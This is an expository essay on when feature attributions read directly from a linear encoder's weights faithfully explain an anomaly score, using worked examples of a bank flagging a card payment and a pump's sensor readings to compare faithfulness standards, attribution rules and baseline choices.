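# Feature attributions read from a linear encoder: when they are faithful and when they fail

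## Linear encoders and the claim made for them

A linear encoder multiplies a list of measurements x by a matrix W and adds a vector b, both the same for every input. The result, z = Wx + b, is another list of numbers, often a shorter one. Many models start with this step and then compute something from z, such as a score for how unusual the input is. Because anyone can inspect W, the people who build these models often say they can trace a score back to the measurements behind it without a separate explanation tool. Whether they are right depends largely on what the model does with z.

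Suppose a bank scores card payments and holds back any payment whose score is too high. For each payment it records the amount, the distance from the cardholder's home and the hour of the day. Each of these is a feature, meaning one measured input variable. The bank expresses them in standard deviations from the average, so that 0 is ordinary. One afternoon the system flags this payment:

| Feature | Value | Weight in z₁ | Weight in z₂ |
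|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance from home | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hour of day | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The encoder here produces two latent values, each a weighted sum of the features. With b = 0, the first is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, and the second is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The first is high for payments that are large and far from home, and the second is high for payments that are large relative to their distance from home. The scoring step turns 2.5 and 0.5 into the final score. It might be another weighted sum, a sum of squares or a neural network.

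The clerk who has to ring the customer wants to know which features were responsible for the result. An attribution gives one number per feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as a vector that divides the credit or blame for a single prediction among the input features. The paper points out that every additive method of this kind, whether or not its users say so, compares the input with a reference, called the baseline. For the bank, the natural baseline is the average payment, with all three features at 0.

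*Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) separates "Why was an alert triggered?" from "What is the cause of the alert?". The clerk may want to know the cause, such as a stolen card, but an attribution can only show what pushed the score up, such as the amount and the distance. That is still useful. People who receive alerts must decide whether to step in and which sensor or attribute to look at first, and regulators increasingly want a clear justification, according to *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026).

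### Where linear encoders occur

The best-known linear encoder is principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data along new axes. The first axis captures as much of the variance as possible, and each later axis captures as much as it can while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, and a linear autoencoder does both with matrices. In *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction*, Pottier, Lesueur and Thorin (2026) describe the linear autoencoder as mathematically equivalent to PCA.

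Plaut explains in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) that a linear autoencoder's weights span the same subspace as PCA's axes but are not the same vectors. Two linear autoencoders can therefore reconstruct the data equally well with different weight matrices, so the weight of the amount in the first latent value may reflect one training run rather than the data.

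Some anomaly detectors put a linear encoder in front of a more complicated model. Researchers also use linear encoders, called linear probes, to study neural networks. They train these small classifiers on a network's internal activations to find out whether a property, such as the sentiment of a text, can be read from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the form as g(Wh + b), with the activations h in place of x. In work on language models, such as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a "feature" is the property that the probe outputs, whereas in a table of payments it is an input column.

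### Post-hoc methods and the reasons to avoid them

In the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, Christoph Molnar divides the field into models that are interpretable by design and post-hoc methods, which explain the output of a finished model. Post-hoc methods are attractive because developers can keep whichever model performs best and explain it afterwards, a point that *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) makes about deep networks in particular.

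The three post-hoc methods most important to compare with a linear encoder are gradient saliency, LIME and SHAP. Gradient saliency, as *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses it, scores each feature by the size of the output's slope with respect to it, which is how fast the output would change if that feature changed slightly. LIME runs the model on random variations of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. SHAP scores each feature by its average effect on the output when it is added to every possible group of the other features.

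LIME and SHAP require a lot of computation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained the predictions of a random forest on census records with only 12 features. KernelSHAP, the common sampling version of SHAP, tried 1,500 groups of features per record and averaged each over 40 background records. Each explanation therefore took 60,000 model evaluations and about 2.5 seconds. At that rate, explaining all 16,281 test records would take more than eleven hours, so Patel explained only 120. Exact SHAP values require even more computation. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note that computing them for neural networks is #P-hard, which computer scientists regard as harder still than NP-hard. In their tests, the standard software for exact values ran out of GPU memory beyond about 20 features. Their own algorithm handled up to 25,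 with a median running time of 316 seconds.

Sampling adds error as well as computation, since two runs on the same record with the same model give different numbers. Patel reran each method with only the random seed changed and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP. In the main experiment, Patel replaced exact ages with coarse bins in six different ways. In four of them, LIME's raw attribution to age changed no more than it had when only the seed changed. A clerk who saw LIME's attributions change from one day to the next might therefore be unable to tell whether anything about the payment had changed.

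Neither complaint applies to gradient saliency, which involves no sampling and needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model, according to Sarpong and Commey's comparison of compute requirements. But as with LIME and SHAP, it is doubtful whether its explanations describe the model at all. *Methods Overview* calls LIME and SHAP "a kind of 'model'" on top of the model they explain, and for that reason perhaps a poor fit for justifying high-stakes decisions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to training, because developers train a model to predict, and nothing in that process ties its internal workings to the explanation someone will later want. A post-hoc method may still give the right explanation, but this is not guaranteed.

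Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues on six attribution methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so two methods often ranked the features quite differently. Sarpong and Commey caution that if two methods use different baselines, or different definitions of an absent feature, they measure different things, and we may learn nothing about the model from their disagreement. This also applies to a linear encoder, because anyone who computes an attribution from its weights still has to choose a baseline.

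### The claim

In *uLEAD-TabPFN*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present an anomaly detector for tabular data. It encodes each record linearly, predicts each latent value from the others with a large pre-trained model, and scores the record by the size of the prediction errors. They argue that because the encoder is linear, a user can trace the errors back to the original features through the encoder's weights, "enabling faithful feature-level attribution without relying on post-hoc explanation techniques". A read-off attribution is one obtained this way, from the encoder's weights and the latent values' contributions to the score. "Faithful" means, roughly, that the attribution describes what the model actually did.

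Similar claims are common for recent anomaly detectors, including ones built quite differently. Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, projects the data onto many directions, flags a point when some projection is extreme, and offers those same directions as the explanation, with no extra computation. Diop objects that SHAP and LIME query the detector again hundreds or thousands of times per point and return only an approximation. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) also claims faithful attributions without using SHAP or LIME. In its test on synthetic anomalies made by shifting known features, the detector's attributions identified those features almost perfectly. This result supports the claim for that detector, but it does not carry over to a different model that calculates attributions differently.

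Lu and colleagues claim that the map from x to z is known exactly and that an attribution of the score is therefore faithful.

The first part is true by construction. Each entry of W is how much one latent value changes when one feature rises by one unit. It is the same for every record, so no sampling or approximation is needed. Pottier and colleagues list as one advantage of a linear encoder that its weights show directly which input features contribute to each latent value. Their statement is about latent values, but the clerk asked about a score.

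Knowing W can be enough to rule out a feature. In the bank's matrix the hour of day has weight 0 in both latent values, so if the score depends on the payment only through z, the hour cannot have affected it, whatever the scoring step is. For the other two features, W is not enough. If the score is z₁, the amount contributed 1.5 and the distance contributed 1, which add up to the score of 2.5. If the score is z₂, the amount again contributed 1.5, but the distance contributed −1, so being far from home made this payment look less suspicious. The clerk would have to give the customer different answers in the two cases, even though the encoder is the same.

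Both of these scoring steps are linear, and the claim holds for them once the calculation includes the scoring weights. The distinction from post-hoc methods also disappears. *Methods Overview* notes that, in a linear regression, multiplying each feature by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives the Shapley values that SHAP computes.

Even squaring z₁ makes the attribution ambiguous. If the score is z₁², it equals 6.25, of which 2.25 comes from the amount alone, 1 from the distance alone, and 3 from their product. W does not determine how to divide that 3, which is nearly half of the score, between the amount and the distance. Dividing it requires a rule from outside the encoder, and some rules are better than others.

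*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) sets a similar requirement. It counts an explanation as aligned with a model only if the model itself contains the attributions and computes its output from them by a simple function. A linear encoder followed by a large pre-trained network does not obviously meet that condition. High accuracy does not help, because according to the paper alignment cannot arise from predictive performance.

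Linear probes have a similar gap. A probe's output can be attributed exactly to the activations it reads, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network depends on it to make a decision. An exact attribution of the probe's output could therefore be a poor guide to how the network makes its decisions.

There is some evidence that attributions taken straight from a detector can go wrong in practice. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) tested three time-series detectors, based on reconstruction, prediction and clustering, that were all good at noticing anomalies. Per-feature scores taken from the detectors' own calculations were almost indistinguishable from random guessing at identifying which features were anomalous. The detectors did worst on faults that touched few features (between 4 and 12 on average)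 and best on faults that touched about 140. The test did not cover linear encoders, and the failure has two possible explanations. The scores may have misdescribed what the detectors responded to, or they may have described it correctly while the detectors responded to features that were not at fault. Only in the first case would the attributions be unfaithful to the model, but in either case they could send a technician to the wrong sensor.

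## What "faithful" can mean for an attribution

The usual definition of a faithful explanation comes from an opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The paper calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be one without the other. If the clerk tells the customer that the amount was unusually large, the customer will probably accept that, even if the amount had little to do with the score.

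Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also advise against comparing explanations with what a person thinks the model should have used, because when the model is wrong, a faithful explanation has to describe the mistake.

The meaning of "reasoning" is less clear for a calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on three assumptions: that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way, that a model treats similar inputs alike for similar reasons, and that the parts of an input contribute independently. The third assumption holds for the bank if the score is z₁, but not if it is z₁², because 3 of the 6.25 points then come from the amount and the distance together.

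They concluded that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They asked instead for measures of how faithful an explanation is. A linear score is an exception, because it is calculated by adding up the features' contributions.

### Later additions and disputes

Researchers have since tried to make the definition measurable, but they haven't agreed on how. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) found that every paper proposing a method to explain a network through concepts discovered in it also proposed a new measure of faithfulness, without comparing it with earlier ones.

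Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that Jacovi and Goldberg left the practical details open. They judge an explanation by whether reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. They had 18 language models explain their own answers, then asked other models to predict those models' answers to slightly altered questions, with and without the explanations. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer, so an explanation method that is informative on average can still mislead a particular customer.

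*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of changing the input, and the changes must be of a kind found in the training data. The second condition matters for the bank because setting a payment's amount to the average and leaving everything else unchanged may produce a payment unlike any in the training data, and the model's score for it may mean little.

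*Aligned explanations in neural networks* uses "faithful" more broadly. It requires that the attributions build the output, but it also counts an explanation as more faithful if it picks out the signal that experts consider relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg would call this second property plausibility.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a convincing reason for the disagreement. An attribution is a list of numbers, and nobody can check whether it is accurate without knowing what the numbers mean. "Amount: 1.5" might mean that the amount accounts for 1.5 points of the total, that the score would drop by 1.5 without it, or only that it mattered more than the distance. They prove that any two of three common measures rank some explanations in opposite orders. Anyone evaluating an attribution therefore has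 to decide what its numbers mean, and justify that choice by how people will use them.

### Four standards

An attribution may have to meet any of these four standards:

- *Completeness:* the attributions add up to the score minus the score at the baseline.
- *Replacement:* if the baseline value replaces a feature's actual value, the score drops by that feature's attribution.
- *Association:* every feature with a nonzero attribution has a statistical association with the target, meaning whatever the model is supposed to predict or detect.
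- *Fault isolation:* the variable that in fact went wrong has the largest attribution.

Anyone who can run the model can check completeness and replacement, because both concern the model. Association and fault isolation depend on facts outside the model, so to check them the bank would need records of real fraud or would have to find out what happened to this payment.

**Completeness.** *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) lists completeness among the properties an attribution method should have. Completeness checks only that the attributions add up to the right total. If the bank's score is z₁², an attribution of 3.75 to the amount and 2.5 to the distance passes, but so does one that gives all 6.25 points to the hour of day, which has no effect on the score.

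**Replacement.** This standard rules out the attribution to the hour, because replacing the hour does not change the score. If the score is z₁, replacing the amount lowers it by 1.5 and replacing the distance lowers it by 1, and these numbers also satisfy completeness. If the score is z₁², replacing the amount lowers it from 6.25 to 1, a drop of 5.25, and replacing the distance lowers it to 2.25, a drop of 4. The drops add up to 9.25, more than the whole score, because each includes the 3 points that the features produce together, so no attribution of z₁² for this payment can meet both standards.

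*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures the degree of faithfulness by infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in score that the attribution predicts and the actual change, over a chosen set of changes to the input. Sarpong and Commey note that the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit, so it depends on the changes chosen. Suppose the bank gives equal weight to replacing the amount, replacing the distance and replacing both. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is then 4.25 for the amount and 3 for the distance, and its predicted change in score is wrong by exactly 1 point in all three cases.

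The conflict is worse for more flexible models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, such as SHAP, that satisfy completeness and treat each feature separately whenever the model does. It proves that for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output. Two models can have the same attributions and behave quite differently near the input, partly because the attributions also depend on what each model does far away, at the baseline. The proof concerns the worst case, but the paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets. The result does not apply to linear models. For other models, the paper recommends running the model again with the feature changed.

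The difference can matter to someone who has been refused a loan. US lenders must tell such applicants the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing them. It divides the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's among the possible reasons. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns the credit history and credit use 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, correcting that figure alone would remove all 4 points, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

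Replacing one feature at a time can also give an attribution of 0 to features that matter. If two problems are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both get 0.

**Association.** *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) requires the features an explanation highlights to be statistically associated with the target. An explanation can meet the replacement standard but fail this one if it highlights a suppressor, a feature that has no association with the target but helps the model correct another feature. For example, a model might use age to correct a blood pressure reading when age is not associated with the disease.

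The opposite can also happen. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index as an input. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index. Changing a person's body mass index could not have changed the prediction, so the attribution fails the replacement standard.

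Chen and colleagues argue that either version of SHAP can be right, depending on the purpose. In a test on loan data, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the version that ignores correlations, which they call "true to the model". They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that accounts for correlations, which they call "true to the data", found more of the 40. The choice remains controversial, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

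This standard is hard to apply to many anomaly detectors because they learn only what ordinary data looks like, without any examples marked as fraud. Until someone supplies confirmed cases, there is no target for a feature to be associated with.

**Fault isolation.** Suppose the shop's card terminal reported the wrong location and the cardholder was at home, so the distance of 2 is an error and the amount of 3 is correct. If the score is z₁, the attributions are still 1.5 for the amount and 1 for the distance. They meet the completeness and replacement standards, but a clerk who follows them would check the amount first. The same can happen in engineering. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) explains that traditional PCA contributions are not guaranteed to be largest for the faulty sensor, even when only one sensor is faulty.

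*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) calls the post-hoc methods LIME and Shapley values "deviation-agnostic" because their explanations are the same whether or not the observed outcome departed from the model's prediction. The paper's own method instead computes how far each variable would have to move to make the observation as likely as possible.

Finding where an anomaly began also requires causal assumptions. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026), for example, assumes a causal graph without loops, no hidden common causes, and independent noise in each variable. An encoder's weights contain none of this information. Even knowing where the anomaly began may not be enough. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes wrong measurements from changes in the process that produces the values. A broken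 terminal and a thief far from the cardholder's home could give the bank the same numbers but call for different responses.

### Whether simple models explain themselves

The claim that a linear encoder needs no separate explanation method resembles Rudin's (2018) argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". A separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it were right everywhere, it could replace the black box.

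Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the fitted model could have reproduced the scores fairly well while using different features from COMPAS.

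This argument supports an attribution only if the whole model is interpretable, so it does not support attributions read from a linear encoder that feeds a large neural network. Rudin also distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, so the argument covers completeness and replacement but not association or fault isolation.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) doubts that linear models are inherently interpretable. One sense of transparency requires that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, which nobody can do with thousands of features. Another requires each input and weight to have an intuitive meaning, which heavily processed inputs often lack. Even weights that look meaningful can change with the choice of features. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative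 depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

These objections do not refute Rudin, who also says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition. A linear model's weights describe the model correctly even if nobody can take them all in, and even if they are a poor guide to whether vaccines work. But the objections do mean that a model's linearity is not enough to show that an explanation is useful. Jacovi and Goldberg go further, arguing that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. They note that some researchers considered attention mechanisms, which weight the parts of an input inside a network, inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on them.

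### Stating the problem first

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that most explanation methods lack a formal definition of the problem they solve. The inventors of LIME, for example, never defined which features it should highlight, so its output became the definition of importance. Axioms such as completeness are useful checks, but they do not define a correct explanation. Tests that remove a feature and look for a drop in performance do not define one either, since they also give high scores to attributions to suppressors.

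They extend the criticism to linear models. The same weights can mean that a model combines independent pieces of information or that it cancels noise, depending on how the features are related. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, a regulator would need to know whether it is using sex to predict performance or removing the influence of sex from another feature.

Haufe and colleagues propose reversing the usual order of work. Developers should first find out what users need to know and state that need as a formal problem, then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data where the right answer is known. Improvements such as robustness come last. As an example of the benefits, they cite work on how a person could change an unfavourable decision. Stating that problem formally let researchers show that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of the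 causes behind the data, which is rarely available, and look for methods that need less knowledge. Haufe and colleagues concede that no formal proof can show that a problem statement captures what users wanted.

They also hold that every common purpose of explanation requires the association standard. That claim seems too strong, because they mention developers who only want to find and remove unused features, and the replacement standard is enough for that. The replacement standard is also the natural one for a customer who disputes a decision. Lipton writes that a useful explanation for such a person must make claims that can be proved false, and the bank can check the claim "the distance added 1 point" by running the model again. Shanklin and colleagues add that the baseline should be close to the threshold for approval, because the applicant wants to know what fell short. The table applies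 the four standards to the bank.

| Purpose | Example | Standard needed |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the model | Does the score depend on the hour of day? | Replacement; also completeness, if the audit must account for the whole score |
| Contesting a decision | Would the payment have gone through if the distance had been smaller? | Replacement, with a baseline that the bank would just have accepted |
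| Finding a fault | Did the terminal report the wrong location? | Fault isolation |
| Learning about the domain | Are payments far from home more often fraudulent? | Association |

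## How to trace a score back to the input features

Computing a read-off attribution takes only a few multiplications and additions. If the score is a weighted sum of the latent values, everyone who uses the same baseline gets the same attributions. If the score is a sum of squares, the attributions also depend on how the terms involving two features are divided between those features, and published methods divide them differently.

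Consider a pump with sensors for temperature, pressure and flow. The readings are in standard deviations from their averages. When the pump works normally, temperature and pressure rise together, and flow falls as pressure rises. The encoder's two latent values measure departures from these patterns:

| | Temperature | Pressure | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Weight in z₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
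| Weight in z₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first latent value is temperature minus pressure, 2 − 1 = 1, so the pump is hotter than expected at this pressure. The second is pressure plus flow, 1 − 1 = 0, so the flow is as low as expected at this pressure.

### The calculation

1. Choose a baseline and subtract it from the input, feature by feature. This gives a list of deviations, d. For the pump, the baseline is the average reading, (0, 0, 0), so d = (2, 1, −1).
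2. Compute the latent values of the input and of the baseline. They differ by Wd, because b is the same in both and cancels. Here b = 0, so the baseline's latent values are 0 and z = Wd = (1, 0).
3. Write the score as a formula in the latent values.
4. Replace latent values in the formula with the weighted sums of deviations that produced them, and collect the terms that belong to each feature.
5. Add up the contributions and compare the total with the score minus the score at the baseline. If they differ by more than rounding, there is a mistake in the calculation or the rule does not satisfy completeness.

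The baseline in step 2 matters because an average input to a linear autoencoder may have nonzero latent values. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows that training a linear autoencoder with offsets such as b is equivalent to subtracting the mean from the data and leaving the offsets out. But in the paper's derivation, training fixes only the combined offset of the encoder and decoder, so the encoder can have any b, provided the decoder makes up for it.

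A linear score has the form v·z, where v is the list of scoring weights. Suppose the score is 2z₁ + z₂, which equals 2 here, so v is (2, 1). Writing z₁ and z₂ in terms of the features gives each feature an effective weight, and the list of these weights is Wᵀv. The effective weight of the pressure is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, and the full list is (2, −1, 1). Multiplying each effective weight by its feature's deviation gives contributions of 4, −1 and −1, which add up to the score of 2.

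The flow has a positive weight but a negative contribution, because the reading is below average. An engineer who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the flow raised the score.

Many anomaly scores are instead the squared length of z, which is the sum of the squared latent values. For the pump this is 1² + 0² = 1. We can divide this score among the features by writing z₁² as z₁ × z₁ and replacing one factor with its formula in terms of the features. This gives 1 × (temperature − pressure), so temperature contributes 2 and pressure −1. The same step for z₂² gives 0 × (pressure + flow), which adds nothing. The contributions of temperature, pressure and flow are therefore 2, −1 and 0, which add up to 1.

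In general, feature k contributes dₖ(Md)ₖ to the score, which is its deviation times the matching entry of Md, where M = WᵀW. For the pump, M has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and Md = (1, −1, 0).

The rule in this formula is an equal split. Written out in full, the pump's score has five terms:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Temperature² | 4 |
| 2 × pressure² | 2 |
| Flow² | 1 |
| −2 × temperature × pressure | −4 |
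| 2 × pressure × flow | −2 |

Each feature gets its own squared term and half of every product with another feature. The pressure gets 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. For the bank's z₁², the same rule attributes 3.75 to the amount and 2.5 to the distance.

In *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022) derive this formula for the squared Mahalanobis distance, a standard outlier score that measures how far a point is from the mean after allowing for the features' variances and correlations. For this score, M is the inverse of the covariance matrix. They prove that the contributions are the score's Shapley values when the mean replaces absent features. The contributions are an intermediate result in computing the distance, so they require almost no extra work.

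Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also calculate contributions for pairs of features, which for the pump are the −4 and −2 in the table. These are worth reporting alongside the single-feature numbers because they are largest when each value is fairly ordinary but the combination is unusual. In that case, an equal split hides where the score came from.

The equal split satisfies completeness but not the replacement standard. It attributes 2 to the temperature, which is twice the score. Setting the temperature to average would make z₁ −1 but leave the score at 1, because a pump that is too cool for its pressure is as unusual as one that is too hot. Setting the pressure to average would raise the score to 5. Setting the flow to average would raise it to 2, although the flow's contribution is 0.

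### Rules that give other answers

A cruder rule takes each latent value's contribution to the score, here 1 and 0, multiplies it by the absolute values of the weights, and adds up the results for each feature. For the pump, this gives 1, 1 and 0. A variant also multiplies by the absolute deviation, which gives 2, 1 and 0. Neither list adds up to the score of 1, and neither shows that the pressure reduced it.

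Diop uses the variant, with the median as the baseline and directions in place of latent values, then divides the attributions by their total. The pump's attributions would become 0.67, 0.33 and 0. They would add up to 1 whatever the score was, so their sum does not show completeness. Diop also labels each feature "too high" or "too low" according to its deviation. The pressure would be labelled too high, but an engineer who followed that label and lowered the pressure to average would raise the score from 1 to 5.

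The variant can still identify the right features. Diop tested it on synthetic anomalies, using a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 when the anomalies were separate shifts in a few features, but only 0.66 when they broke a correlation while leaving each feature nearly normal. The missing signs explain little of this drop, because a second rule that lets positive and negative effects cancel before taking the absolute value scored only 0.68.

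Both of Diop's rules multiply by the deviation, which may be part of the reason. Suppose the pump's thermometer is stuck at its average while the pressure is 2 and the flow is −2. The score is 4, because the temperature should have risen with the pressure. Any rule that multiplies by the deviation gives the temperature 0, and the equal split attributes all 4 points to the pressure. The cruder rule, which ignores deviations, gives 4 to both the temperature and the pressure, so an engineer using it would at least know to check the thermometer.

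Garthwaite and Koch (2016), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Individual Variables to a Quadratic Form*, propose a rule with no negative contributions that still satisfies completeness. They rewrite the score as a sum of squares of new variables, one for each feature, and choose these to correlate as strongly as possible with the features they stand for. Each feature's contribution is the square of its new variable. When every feature has unit variance, the new variables are M^½d, where M^½ is the symmetric square root of M. This gives the pump contributions of about 0.622, 0.333 and 0.045. (Their derivation assumes that M has an inverse, which the pump's M lacks because there are fewer latent values than features, but the contributions still add up to 1.)

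| Rule | Temperature | Pressure | Flow | Total | What it answers | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | How much of the score does each feature account for, if features share their products equally? | The effect of changing one feature |
| Absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Which features feed the latent values that raised the score? | Sign, completeness, the size of the deviation |
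| Absolute weights and deviations | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Which of those features are also far from the baseline? | Sign, completeness |
| Closest new variables | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.045 | 1 | How large is each feature's share, if no share may be negative? | Sign |

Garthwaite and Koch concede that usually no division is unquestionably best, but they expect sensible divisions to agree broadly when each new variable is close to its feature. The rules agree poorly for the pump. They all rank the temperature first or joint first, but they disagree about whether the pressure raised the score. The equal split is the best default for most purposes because it satisfies completeness and shows when one feature offsets another.

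A published example shows why the sum check is worth doing. Lu and colleagues explain the score of the record that their detector ranked most anomalous in a data set on diseased trees. The score is 75.4, but the attributions to the five features add up to 24.2. For completeness to hold, the baseline would have to score about 51, which would be strange for an average record. The contributions of the latent values don't match the score either. They add up to about 164.5, and the paper defines the score as their average, which is 32.9.

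All five attributions are positive. The largest, 6.2, goes to near-infrared reflectance, which was only 0.13 standard deviations from its mean, while red reflectance, at 3.7 standard deviations, gets 4.0. A rule based on absolute weights could produce this pattern. The pattern could still be informative, because the detector is meant to detect broken relationships, and a feature with an ordinary value can break one. But it doesn't follow that near-infrared reflectance accounts for 6.2 of the 75.4 points.

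### Choosing the baseline

According to Sarpong and Commey, most attributions use one of four baselines: all zeros, the mean, an average over many records, or a reference designed for the type of data, such as a blurred version of an image. All zeros is the same as the mean if the features are standardised. On raw data, all zeros may be an impossible input, such as a running pump with no pressure.

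The choice of baseline can change the explanation. Suppose the pump is running at full load, where a normal reading is (1, 1, 0). The linear score at this baseline is 1, and the deviations from it are (1, 0, −1), so the features contribute 2, 0 and −1 to the remaining 1 point. The pressure no longer contributes, because it is normal for a pump at full load.

For a squared-length score, changing the baseline also changes the formula, because the score at the new baseline may not be 0. The contribution of feature k becomes its deviation from the baseline times entry k of Wᵀ(z + z′), where z′ holds the latent values at the baseline. At full load, z′ = (0, 1) and the contributions are 1, 0 and −1. They correctly add up to 0, since the reading and the baseline both score 1. The temperature and flow mattered when the reading was compared with a pump at full load, whereas the temperature and pressure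 mattered when it was compared with an average pump.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the same effect in a forecasting model for the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model whose states circle around two lobes. The paper uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a baseline and the input. With the mean as the baseline, the method treated the two lobes roughly alike. Moving the baseline to an extreme state at the edge of one lobe changed the explanations. According to the paper, an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from the baseline.

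The median is a good choice when the data already contain anomalies, because a few extreme records can shift the mean but hardly affect the median. Like the mean, the median may not match any real record, since the median temperature and the median pressure need not occur together.

Averaging over many baselines avoids this, because each baseline is a real record. It gives the same result as using the mean for a linear score, but not for a squared-length score, because the contributions then add up to the score minus the average score. Suppose temperature and pressure have a correlation of 0.5, and pressure and flow a correlation of −0.5. The pump's average score is then 2, and the contributions of this reading are 1.5, −2 and −0.5, which total −1. From the negative total, the engineer would learn that the reading is more ordinary than average, which the contributions of 2, −1 and 0 do not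 show.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a baseline should be neutral for the model, and so should lie on the boundary between two decisions. For an anomaly detector, such a baseline would be a reading that only just avoids an alarm, and the contributions would add up to the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold. Many readings meet this condition, so choosing one requires a further criterion. Morasso and colleagues search for suitable points on the boundary and select one for each input.

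No baseline suits every question. For the pump, I would use the full-load reading if the engineer already knows the load is high, and the average if the high load might be the problem.

### Units and signs

Changing a feature's units in a finished model does not change its contribution if the rule multiplies the weight by the deviation from average. For example, if one standard deviation of temperature is 5 degrees, a reading 2 standard deviations above average is 10 degrees above average. Switching to degrees changes the weight in z₁ from 1 to 0.2, so the contribution is still 2. The absolute-weights rule uses only the weight, so it would now give temperature 0.2 instead of 1, and pressure would look five times as important relative to temperature as before.

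If the developers retrain the encoder in the new units, even the contributions may change. *Seven confluence principles*, a study of methods for assigning charges to atoms, explains that doubling one variable changes the result of PCA on the covariance matrix but not on the correlation matrix. If the pump's pressure were in pascals and its temperature in degrees, the first axis would be almost entirely pressure because the pressure values are so large. Standardising the features before training prevents this.

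The data used for standardising also determine what 0 means. Lu and colleagues standardise with the mean and standard deviation of a sample of at most 500 normal records. For larger data sets, they sort the records into 100 clusters and draw equally from each, so rare types of normal record count as much as common ones. A value of 0 may therefore differ from the average of all normal records.

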